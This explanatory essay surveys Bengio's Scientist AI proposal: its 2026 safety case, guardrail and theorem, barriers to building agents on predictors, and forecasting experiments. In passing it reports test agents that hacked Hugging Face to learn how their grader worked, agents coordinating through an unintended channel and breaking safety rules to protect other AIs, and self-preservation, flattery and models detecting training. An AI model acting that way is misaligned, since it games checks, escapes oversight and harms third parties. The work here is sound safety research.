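Scientist AI has two parts. The *world model* generates theories about what causes what, in ordinary or formal language. (Earlier sections use the term differently, for frame and state predictors.) The world model weights each theory by its simplicity and by how well it explains the data. As in Solomonoff's method, each extra bit of length halves a theory's initial weight. The *inference machine* is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the answer's probability, averaged over the theories.

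Suppose two theories describe how a new cleaning fluid affects water pipes. The first is two bits shorter, so it starts with four times the weight, but the test results are twice as likely under the second. The first therefore ends up with twice the weight of the second. If the first theory gives a 1% chance that the fluid will burst a pipe and the second gives 40%, the weighted average is (2 × 1% + 1 × 40%) / 3 = 14%. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report 1%. Bengio and colleagues see this averaging as a safety feature, because a theory that predicts harm still raises the estimated risk when another theory is more likely.

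They separate the two parts because describing how the world works can be much simpler than answering questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network. Once the world model has good theories, it can generate as many practice questions as the inference machine needs. More computing power should then bring the answers closer to the one correct probability for each question. The researchers contrast this with reward training, where a more capable system may be better at finding unintended ways to earn reward.

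The system could also estimate how much each experiment is likely to reduce uncertainty about the theories, and humans would carry out the best ones. This partly answers Gwern's argument that a good predictor has to choose its own data.

#### How it could become an agent

Bengio and colleagues discuss several ways agency could return. One, which Bostrom raised about oracles, is that the system might make the world more predictable to improve its accuracy. To prevent this, they want to train it only on fixed data, so that it can reduce its errors only by changing its own weights.

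Some questions have more than one accurate answer, as in the earlier example of a forecast that causes a bank run. A hidden goal could influence which one the system gives. To avoid this, users can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, an idea the researchers take partly from Hubinger and colleagues. But if the imagined situation contradicts everything the system knows, its probability is zero and any answer is equally valid, so a hidden goal could again influence the choice. The system should therefore reject such questions.

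Memory is another way a predictor can become an agent. An agent needs a lasting record of its goal and situation, so the design keeps no memory between questions. A scaffold can get around this by storing the record outside the predictor. Asking for plans is also risky, because searching for plans likely to succeed resembles searching for reward.

Finally, a theory that explains the data might also describe an agent with a hidden agenda. The researchers think the preference for short theories makes this unlikely, since an agenda that takes 10 extra bits to describe reduces the theory's starting weight by a factor of 1,024. But they acknowledge that this threat needs more research.

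Because the full system would take years, the proposal also includes an interim version, in which an existing language model learns to estimate the risk of an agent's proposed actions. That version would start from a model that imitates people, which the long-term design is meant to avoid.

### The 2026 safety case

In mid-2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* presented the mathematical case for the long-term design. The paper covers only the predictor and argues that training is very unlikely to produce one with a dangerous hidden goal.

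#### Marking claims as claims

Before training, software would sort every record as either a fact or something that someone said. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would count as facts. Everything else would be recorded as something said, with the source and date. For example, "Hello!" would become a record that a certain person said hello, and the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards would become a record that the society said so in 2025.

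To explain why someone made a claim, the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. Suppose the predictor starts with a 70% probability that the product is safe, and a company would call its product safe 99% of the time if it were and 90% of the time if it weren't. The company's statement raises the probability only to 72%. If an independent laboratory would approve 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, its approval would raise the original 70% to 96%. A model that only continued text might repeat the company's claim because companies often make it.

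The paper sets out requirements for this sorting but no finished method.

#### Training that never rewards consequences

The second requirement is that training never favour a predictor for the effects of its answers. Training may penalise a predictor for giving the wrong probability of an election result, but not for helping the wrong candidate win. The rule also bars developers from choosing the saved version of the model that had the best results in use, since that would be a mild form of reward training. Developers can record what happened after they released a prediction, but only as ordinary data for a later training run.

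The paper also gives a formal version, called *consequence invariance*. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely at the outset, swapping them should make no difference to the training. In one example, a point moves left or right along a line, partly influenced by published forecasts. To steer the point to +5, a predictor has to push it right from both +2 and −2. But a predictor that treats left and right alike must push in opposite directions from those two positions, so it can't steer the point to +5.

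The protection is incomplete because steering the point to 0 treats left and right alike, so it doesn't break the rule. A real network will also make lopsided errors, so the paper requires this symmetry of the training process, not of every predictor it produces.

#### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the probability p of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds the answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the *log-odds* of harm, log[p/(1 − p)], by at least a threshold α.

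Suppose α is 0.5. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2% adds 0.70, so the system withholds it. An answer that raises it from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 0.69, so the system withholds that too, even though the absolute increase is a tenth as large. An answer that raises it from 1% to 1.1% adds only 0.10, so the system allows it.

One hundred answers that each added 0.05 would all pass, but together they would raise a 0.01% risk to about 1.5%. The safety case therefore needs a second limit for the system as a whole, and it does not specify how to divide that limit among individual answers. It also depends on silence being safe, which may not hold if someone is asking how to treat a poisoning.

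#### The theorem

The same predictor supplies both the answers and the estimates of harm, so the guardrail fails if the predictor underestimates the harm its answers cause. The paper calls a predictor *dangerous* if its answers would still raise the risk of the specified harm above the system-wide limit after passing the guardrail. The theorem bounds the chance that training produces one:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

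We sort predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks have random weights. C is the largest factor by which training can raise the share in a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million at any point in training.

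The wider safety argument relies on four assumptions:

- Dangerous predictors are rare in every band, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors.
- Training doesn't make them much more common, because it never rewards the consequences of answers.
- Nobody has chosen the data or the initial weighting of theories to steer the system towards harm.
- An ideal predictor would itself be safe behind the guardrail.

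The proof takes a few lines, and nearly all the difficulty is in the assumptions. According to the paper, nobody can directly calculate R or C. Researchers could show that R isn't small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

The paper uses a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate how rare dangerous predictors are. Harming 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors would make any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

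The paper stresses that this is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the independence assumption. One mistaken belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors held that belief, at least 1% would be dangerous. The paper argues that a mistake this systematic would usually conflict with other evidence and so raise the training error. That is plausible for flattery, which psychologists have studied, but less so for harms that nobody has seen before.

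Another, simpler result doesn't depend on C or R. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the ideal one, and its behaviour behind the guardrail should become as safe as the ideal predictor's. But any real training run stops before reaching that limit.

### Objections and replies

The paper answers several objections, some more convincingly than others. One is that a predictor that minimises its errors might learn to influence the world it predicts. The paper replies that training on fixed past records gives this behaviour no advantage, which is convincing as long as developers keep to the rules. Another is that training might accidentally create a goal-seeking process inside the network. The reply to this relies on the theorem, so it is only as good as the estimates of C and R.

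The theories that best explain the data might also include a malicious agent. The paper argues that an honest predictor would then predict harm from that agent, which would make the guardrail stricter.

When several forecasts would each make themselves true, the surrounding software would use written rules to choose one. In the bank example, it could publish the 10% forecast because the 95% one would cause a run. The software would be choosing a forecast for its consequences, but people can inspect the rule it uses.

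The replies about truth are more tentative. Some claims, such as moral ones, may have no agreed answer. The system can still record who made them, but the paper doesn't claim that it will discover moral truths. In many other areas, almost all the data consist of people's claims, so the predictor might never learn to distinguish what is true from what people say. According to the paper, the simplest explanation of people's claims will usually involve the facts. If a hundred people in Montreal mention rain, it probably rained. This works less well for myths, which people repeat because they heard them from others. The paper treats the idea as an assumption that researchers need to test.

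The safety case also doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The predictor has to explain its answers in words, and training penalises explanations that don't support them, but a network might contain knowledge it can't express in words. Exact calculation over all possible theories is also impossible, so the paper recommends wide safety margins and withholding answers when the predictor is too uncertain.

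The last objection is that useful AI has to run experiments, use tools and learn from the results, so a passive predictor would lose to its competitors. The reply is that the surrounding software can do all of this and pass the results to the predictor as information. But the predictor can't train on feedback from its own interactions. This could be a large commercial disadvantage, because companies trained their best coding agents on such feedback. LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but a predictor that only makes accurate forecasts may not perform as well as an agent that has practised a task thousands of times.

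### Why reward-trained agents misbehave

A series of incidents in 2026 made the alternative look worse. Lu and Bengio describe OpenAI tests in which each agent was supposed to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret code. The agents found a way to calculate the codes without exploiting the flaws, but they assumed that the grader would check their activity records. To find out how the grader worked, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The grader in fact checked only the codes. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared service not meant for communication, and roughly 700 took part in the attack.

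In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio attributes these behaviours both to pre-training, in which models imitate people who were pursuing goals, and to reinforcement learning. After training ends, a model trained on reward behaves as if it were still pursuing its rewards. Bengio notes that words like "seek" are shorthand and imply nothing about consciousness.

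Bengio uses this account to explain three kinds of misbehaviour:

- **Flattery** arises because people often give higher ratings to answers they want to hear than to true ones.
- **Self-preservation** can arise without anyone rewarding it, because a system has to keep running to achieve almost any other goal. It is also a common theme in human writing.
- **Coordination** helps whenever several agents have overlapping goals, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

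The account fits the incidents well, but the incidents don't show how much imitation and reward training each contributed, because these models had gone through both. Lu and Bengio suspect imitation when the behaviour doesn't help with the user's task, as when agents break safety rules to protect other AIs. Researchers could test this by comparing a base model with reward-trained versions of it in the same scaffold. If the base model misbehaved as often as the reward-trained versions, that would support Bengio's worry about imitation and count against plans that rely on predicting human authors.

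### Evidence so far

The incidents show that current agents can be dangerous, but they don't test Scientist AI. The most direct evidence for the design comes from experiments on its components. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which neural networks learned to generate causal theories and weight them roughly correctly. Those theories were short and limited to particular subjects, and nobody had yet shown that the method scales to anything close to all human knowledge.

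LawZero's *Research* page also describes an experiment on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed each model's internal calculations while it processed one sentence, either by blanking out some values or by adding random noise, and then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers sometimes blank out values during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. This is a reason to worry about systems that behave differently under observation, but the experiment didn't test whether a Scientist AI would be honest.

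The 2026 safety case proposes more relevant tests. One is to ask the predictor the same factual question in different words or languages and check whether its probabilities agree. Another is to compare its answers about what is true with its answers about what people say. Researchers could also train an existing language model on the sorted data for early evidence about accuracy and safety, although the final design is meant to be trained from scratch.

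### What the safety case leaves out

The safety case doesn't cover people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor, for instance by asking it how to build a weapon. It also doesn't cover mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, even when they cause serious harm. It leaves out deliberate attacks on the system, interactions between several predictors, and larger agents built on the predictor.

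The last of these exclusions is the most important in practice, because LawZero intends to build such agents and calls agentic extensions "precisely the directions of current research". Lu and Bengio describe how one might work. A scaffold receives a goal and proposes an action, such as installing a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Software then compares these estimates with fixed limits and installs the patch, asks a human or chooses something safer. The theorem applies to the predictor's hidden goals but not to the scaffold's choice of patches, which needs a separate safety case.

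## Can a predictor be kept from becoming an agent?

A proof that a predictor has no hidden goals wouldn't stop someone from building an agent on it. Plans for non-agentic AI can involve three separate claims:

- The predictor has no goals of its own.
- Nobody will build an agent on it.
- It will be good enough in time to matter.

Few plans need all three, so an objection that defeats one plan may leave another untouched.

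| What the predictor is for | Must it be free of goals? | Must nobody build an agent on it? | How good must it be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the actions of other AIs | Yes | No | Able to foresee the harm that the newest agents could do |
| Producing research, as in Hubinger and colleagues' plan | Yes | Yes, until the research pays off | About as good as skilled researchers |
| Serving as the core of an agent with readable code | Yes | No, since building one is the plan | Good enough for the agent to compete with reward-trained ones |
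| Replacing agents altogether | Yes | Yes, permanently | Useful enough that few people want an agent |

The historical lags are mainly evidence about whether anyone will build an agent. Recent language models were running as agents within about a month of publication, though useful results often took a year or more. If anybody wants an agent, a plan that depends on a published predictor staying passive for ten years will probably fail, but a research project that takes only a few months might finish before someone builds one. The lags are not evidence about whether a predictor has a hidden goal, because Auto-GPT would have appeared just as quickly if GPT-4 had had one.

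A predictor used as a guardrail to check other AIs' actions is meant for a world that already has agents, so one more agent doesn't defeat its purpose. But it only works if the owners of dangerous agents use it. If nine companies run their agents behind the guardrail and a tenth doesn't, it can't stop the tenth company's agents.

The guardrail also has to be ready in time. In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), Bengio said he was increasingly confident of success "in a reasonable number of years". In the year to February 2026, METR's 50% time horizon for the best agents grew from about 50 minutes to about 12 hours. A guardrail can be less capable than the agents it checks if spotting harm is easier than planning it. Almost anyone can see that deleting a hospital's backups is dangerous, but few people would notice a deliberate flaw in 5,000 lines of new code.

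### Barriers to building an agent

A developer can keep a predictor's weights private and sell only its answers. Outsiders then can't train it on reward, the step that made language models useful as agents, but they can still run it in a scaffold, as they did with GPT-3 and GPT-4. Keeping the weights private also makes it harder for independent researchers to look for hidden goals, and it doesn't prevent the developer's own staff from turning the predictor into an agent, as Google's did with PaLM. LawZero has appointed a board to help decide whom to work with and how to share its research, because Bengio fears that even a safe method could become "a tool of domination", as Goldman reports.

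Limiting the number of questions each customer can ask would stop planners that search widely. PlaNet, for example, needed 120,000 predicted steps for every decision. But an agent like Auto-GPT needs only about 50 questions for a 50-step task, so a limit of 1,000 questions a day would still allow 20 such tasks. The same limit would make the predictor useless as a guardrail. If 1,200 agents each act once every ten seconds, checking every action takes more than 10 million questions a day. The developer could give guardrail customers a higher limit, but would then have to make sure they weren't using the predictor to plan.

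Developers could also make the predictor refuse to rate plans. But a traveller who can't ask which route is best can still ask how often each train and flight runs late, then work out each route's expected score. Complicated plans are harder to split into such questions, so refusal would slow some people down. It would also rule out the guardrail, which works by rating proposed actions. Letting the predictor rate plans only for harm doesn't solve the problem, because someone who wants to cause harm can submit 100 plans and carry out the one rated most harmful.

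Laws could restrict how people use a predictor instead of what it answers. Mitchell and colleagues would rule out systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. They prefer *semi-autonomous* systems, in which people keep some control, for example by deciding which functions a program can call. They worry, among other things, that an outsider could hijack an agent, instruct it to leak confidential data, and use the data to ruin someone's reputation or find more victims.

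Their distinction is hard to apply. A coding agent that writes and runs code in a sealed test environment may count as staying within constraints set in advance. Tallinn's master program could also be permitted, since it needs only a loop and one fixed function for sending data. A law that required human approval for every step would be clearer, but at 20 seconds per approval, a 500-step task would take up nearly three hours of someone's time.

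Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the non-profit Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, proposed broader limits in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025). He considers AI most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under his proposal, developers of such systems would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm even if they hadn't been careless. Systems that lack one of these properties would face lighter rules. A capable predictor has generality and intelligence but little autonomy, so a user could move it into the most dangerous class by adding a scaffold.

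Aguirre also proposed capping the training of any one model at 10^27 calculations. The cap applies to training, so adding a scaffold later can't get around it. But the cap would also limit how accurate a guardrail could become.

### Does giving up agency make predictions worse?

Gwern argued that a system learns more if it can choose its own data. If that effect is large, a predictor that never acts will learn less than agents do, and a guardrail built from such a predictor will have a less accurate model of the world than the agents it checks.

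A theorem shows how closely agency and prediction are connected. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that can reach a wide range of goals with several steps must contain a world model, even if nobody trained it to predict anything. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which the chance p that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent receives goals of up to n steps, and its chance of reaching each one is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate every p with an error of at most

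√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For p = 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most 0.01 for goals of 5,001 steps. If the agent is only half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent, the limit for 51 steps rises to 0.14. An agent that can handle long goals must therefore contain an accurate model, even if it often fails.

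The estimates come from having the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot is about to pull a lever 50 times and has to commit to getting either at most k payouts or more than k. If it chooses "more than k" for every k up to 14 and "at most k" from 15 upwards, the lever probably pays out about 30% of the time. The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results, which Richens and colleagues proved can choose perfectly without containing any world model.

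They also tested the method in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The original proof covers only agents that see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of the state, and to less general agents.

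The theorem shows that general agents need good predictions, but it is no reason to think that good predictors must be agents. It does make keeping a predictor private a weaker barrier, because if a company sells an agent built on the predictor, customers could in principle recover much of it from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues suggest using this for safety, by extracting world models from capable agents and checking plans against them. That works only if the agent pursues the goals people give it, and they tested extraction in an environment with 20 states, far fewer than the real world has.

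#### What reward training does to forecasts

Experiments on forecasting suggest that what a reward measures matters more than whether one is used. A forecaster is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often events happen. For example, 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance should happen. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models are well calibrated when they answer factual questions briefly. They asked each question many times and measured the model's confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer.

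Suppose that, on some questions, a model gives its most likely answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% to 60% would improve its predictions of text, so pre-training tends to make this correction. RL that gives 1 point for each right answer raises the percentage instead. If there are only two possible answers, giving the most likely one 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while always giving it scores 0.60. The model ends up 100% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time.

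Nakkiran and colleagues found that RL instruction-tuning breaks calibration, and so does having the model reason at length before answering. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that this happens even when accuracy improves. It attributes part of the problem to tests that score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, which makes guessing the better strategy.

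Training a model to be helpful can make it worse at predicting people. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 base models and versions trained on human preferences predicted more than 10,000 decisions by real people. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, the base models predicted better by nearly ten to one. They were worse at predicting one-shot games and the first round of longer ones. Shapira and colleagues think preference training teaches models what people ought to do, which predicts behaviour well until players start to retaliate or return favours.

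Rewarding accuracy improves calibration. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 110,000 questions with known outcomes, many of them from the betting site Polymarket. They penalized the model by the squared error of each forecast. Its average error on new questions fell from 0.215 to 0.192, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 0.089 to 0.054. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that, after similar training, forecast better than a much larger one.

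This kind of training leaves the model a predictor, because the events it forecasts had already happened. But the learning rule can make the model overconfident. In one of Turtel and colleagues' runs with DeepSeek's rule, 39% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. The rule divides by the spread of the rewards, which shrinks the large penalties that discourage overconfidence. Without that division, only 8% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%.

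#### Does a forecaster have to do its own research?

Choosing what to search for is closer to agency. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train a model that looks for its own evidence before forecasting. Its calibration error fell by 31%, from 0.185 to 0.128. But the error fell by 39%, from 0.170 to 0.103, in a version without search, so learning to search probably wasn't the main cause. The trained model's average squared error was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. Both did slightly worse than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25.

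The forecasting company Mantic instead had separate agents gather the research in advance and used RL to train only the model that made the forecasts. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* gives the results on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the leading general models. Without the research and some special forecasting tools, training added only 3 points. A predictor therefore seems to need good information, but a separate system can gather it.

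These experiments can't show how a pure predictor would compare with the best forecasting systems. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that those systems are usually general models such as ChatGPT or Claude in a scaffold. Such models have already gone through reward training. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records, though the institute had last collected the humans' forecasts in 2024.

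*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more direct contest, in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A pure predictor with the same research might do as well as these bots, but nobody seems to have entered one.

### Agents made from honest predictors

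Building an agent on a predictor may be part of the solution, as it is in LawZero's approach. An agent's goals can come from the people it imitates, from training that selects for success, or from its scaffold. Only the goals in the scaffold are written in a form that people can read.

Suppose a company wants an agent to buy office supplies. It could train a model with RL on thousands of purchases, and whatever goal the model learned would be spread across billions of weights. It could instead write a scaffold around a predictor, with a budget of £200, a list of approved shops, and a rule to buy the cheapest item with at least a 95% predicted chance of arriving by Friday. An auditor can read and change the second agent's goal, and look up every question the scaffold sent to the predictor.

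This argument depends heavily on the predictor having no goals, since a predictor with goals could give dishonest predictions that mislead the auditor as well as the scaffold. The system also needs a source of candidate actions. If that source is a language model that imitates people, its suggestions may reintroduce some of their goals.

Competition is a more practical difficulty. A company that avoids reward training may lose customers to rivals with better agents. It might try to catch up by having a program test thousands of scaffolds and keep the most profitable. But this selects for success, as reward training does, and the winning code may be too tangled to read. The company could reduce this risk by testing only scaffolds that people can understand and judging them on many kinds of task.

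### The planning overhang

Some people worry that good predictors will make every later agent more dangerous. An agent that can consult an excellent predictor doesn't have to be good at planning itself, so people may not get time to learn from the mistakes of early agents that plan badly. The longer predictors improve before anyone builds an agent on them, the bigger the jump in capability when somebody does. This is a *planning overhang*, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which powerful computers already exist when someone finds the software to exploit them.

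Better predictors may also help agents more than they help people. Suppose people score 60 on some scale of planning ability and agents score 20. A predictor that raises anyone who uses it to 60 doesn't help people, but it triples the agents' score. If so, making predictors more reliable could do harm, and it might even be safer to build agents early, while predictors are still weak.

In the years after GPT-4, OpenAI's agents improved far more than its base models, which gives this argument some support. Reward training could probably have produced much of the agents' ability from the earlier base models.

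However, the leading companies now release their models as agents from the start, which leaves less time for an overhang to build up. The argument applies more to a predictor that its developer keeps passive for years, as LawZero might. A thief would gain little by stealing that predictor unless it was better than the ones already inside agents. A much better predictor will make a better guardrail, but also a more dangerous agent. Using it only to check other AIs can still work when others build agents on ordinary predictors, but its developer may have to keep the weights secret for as long as it outperforms those predictors.
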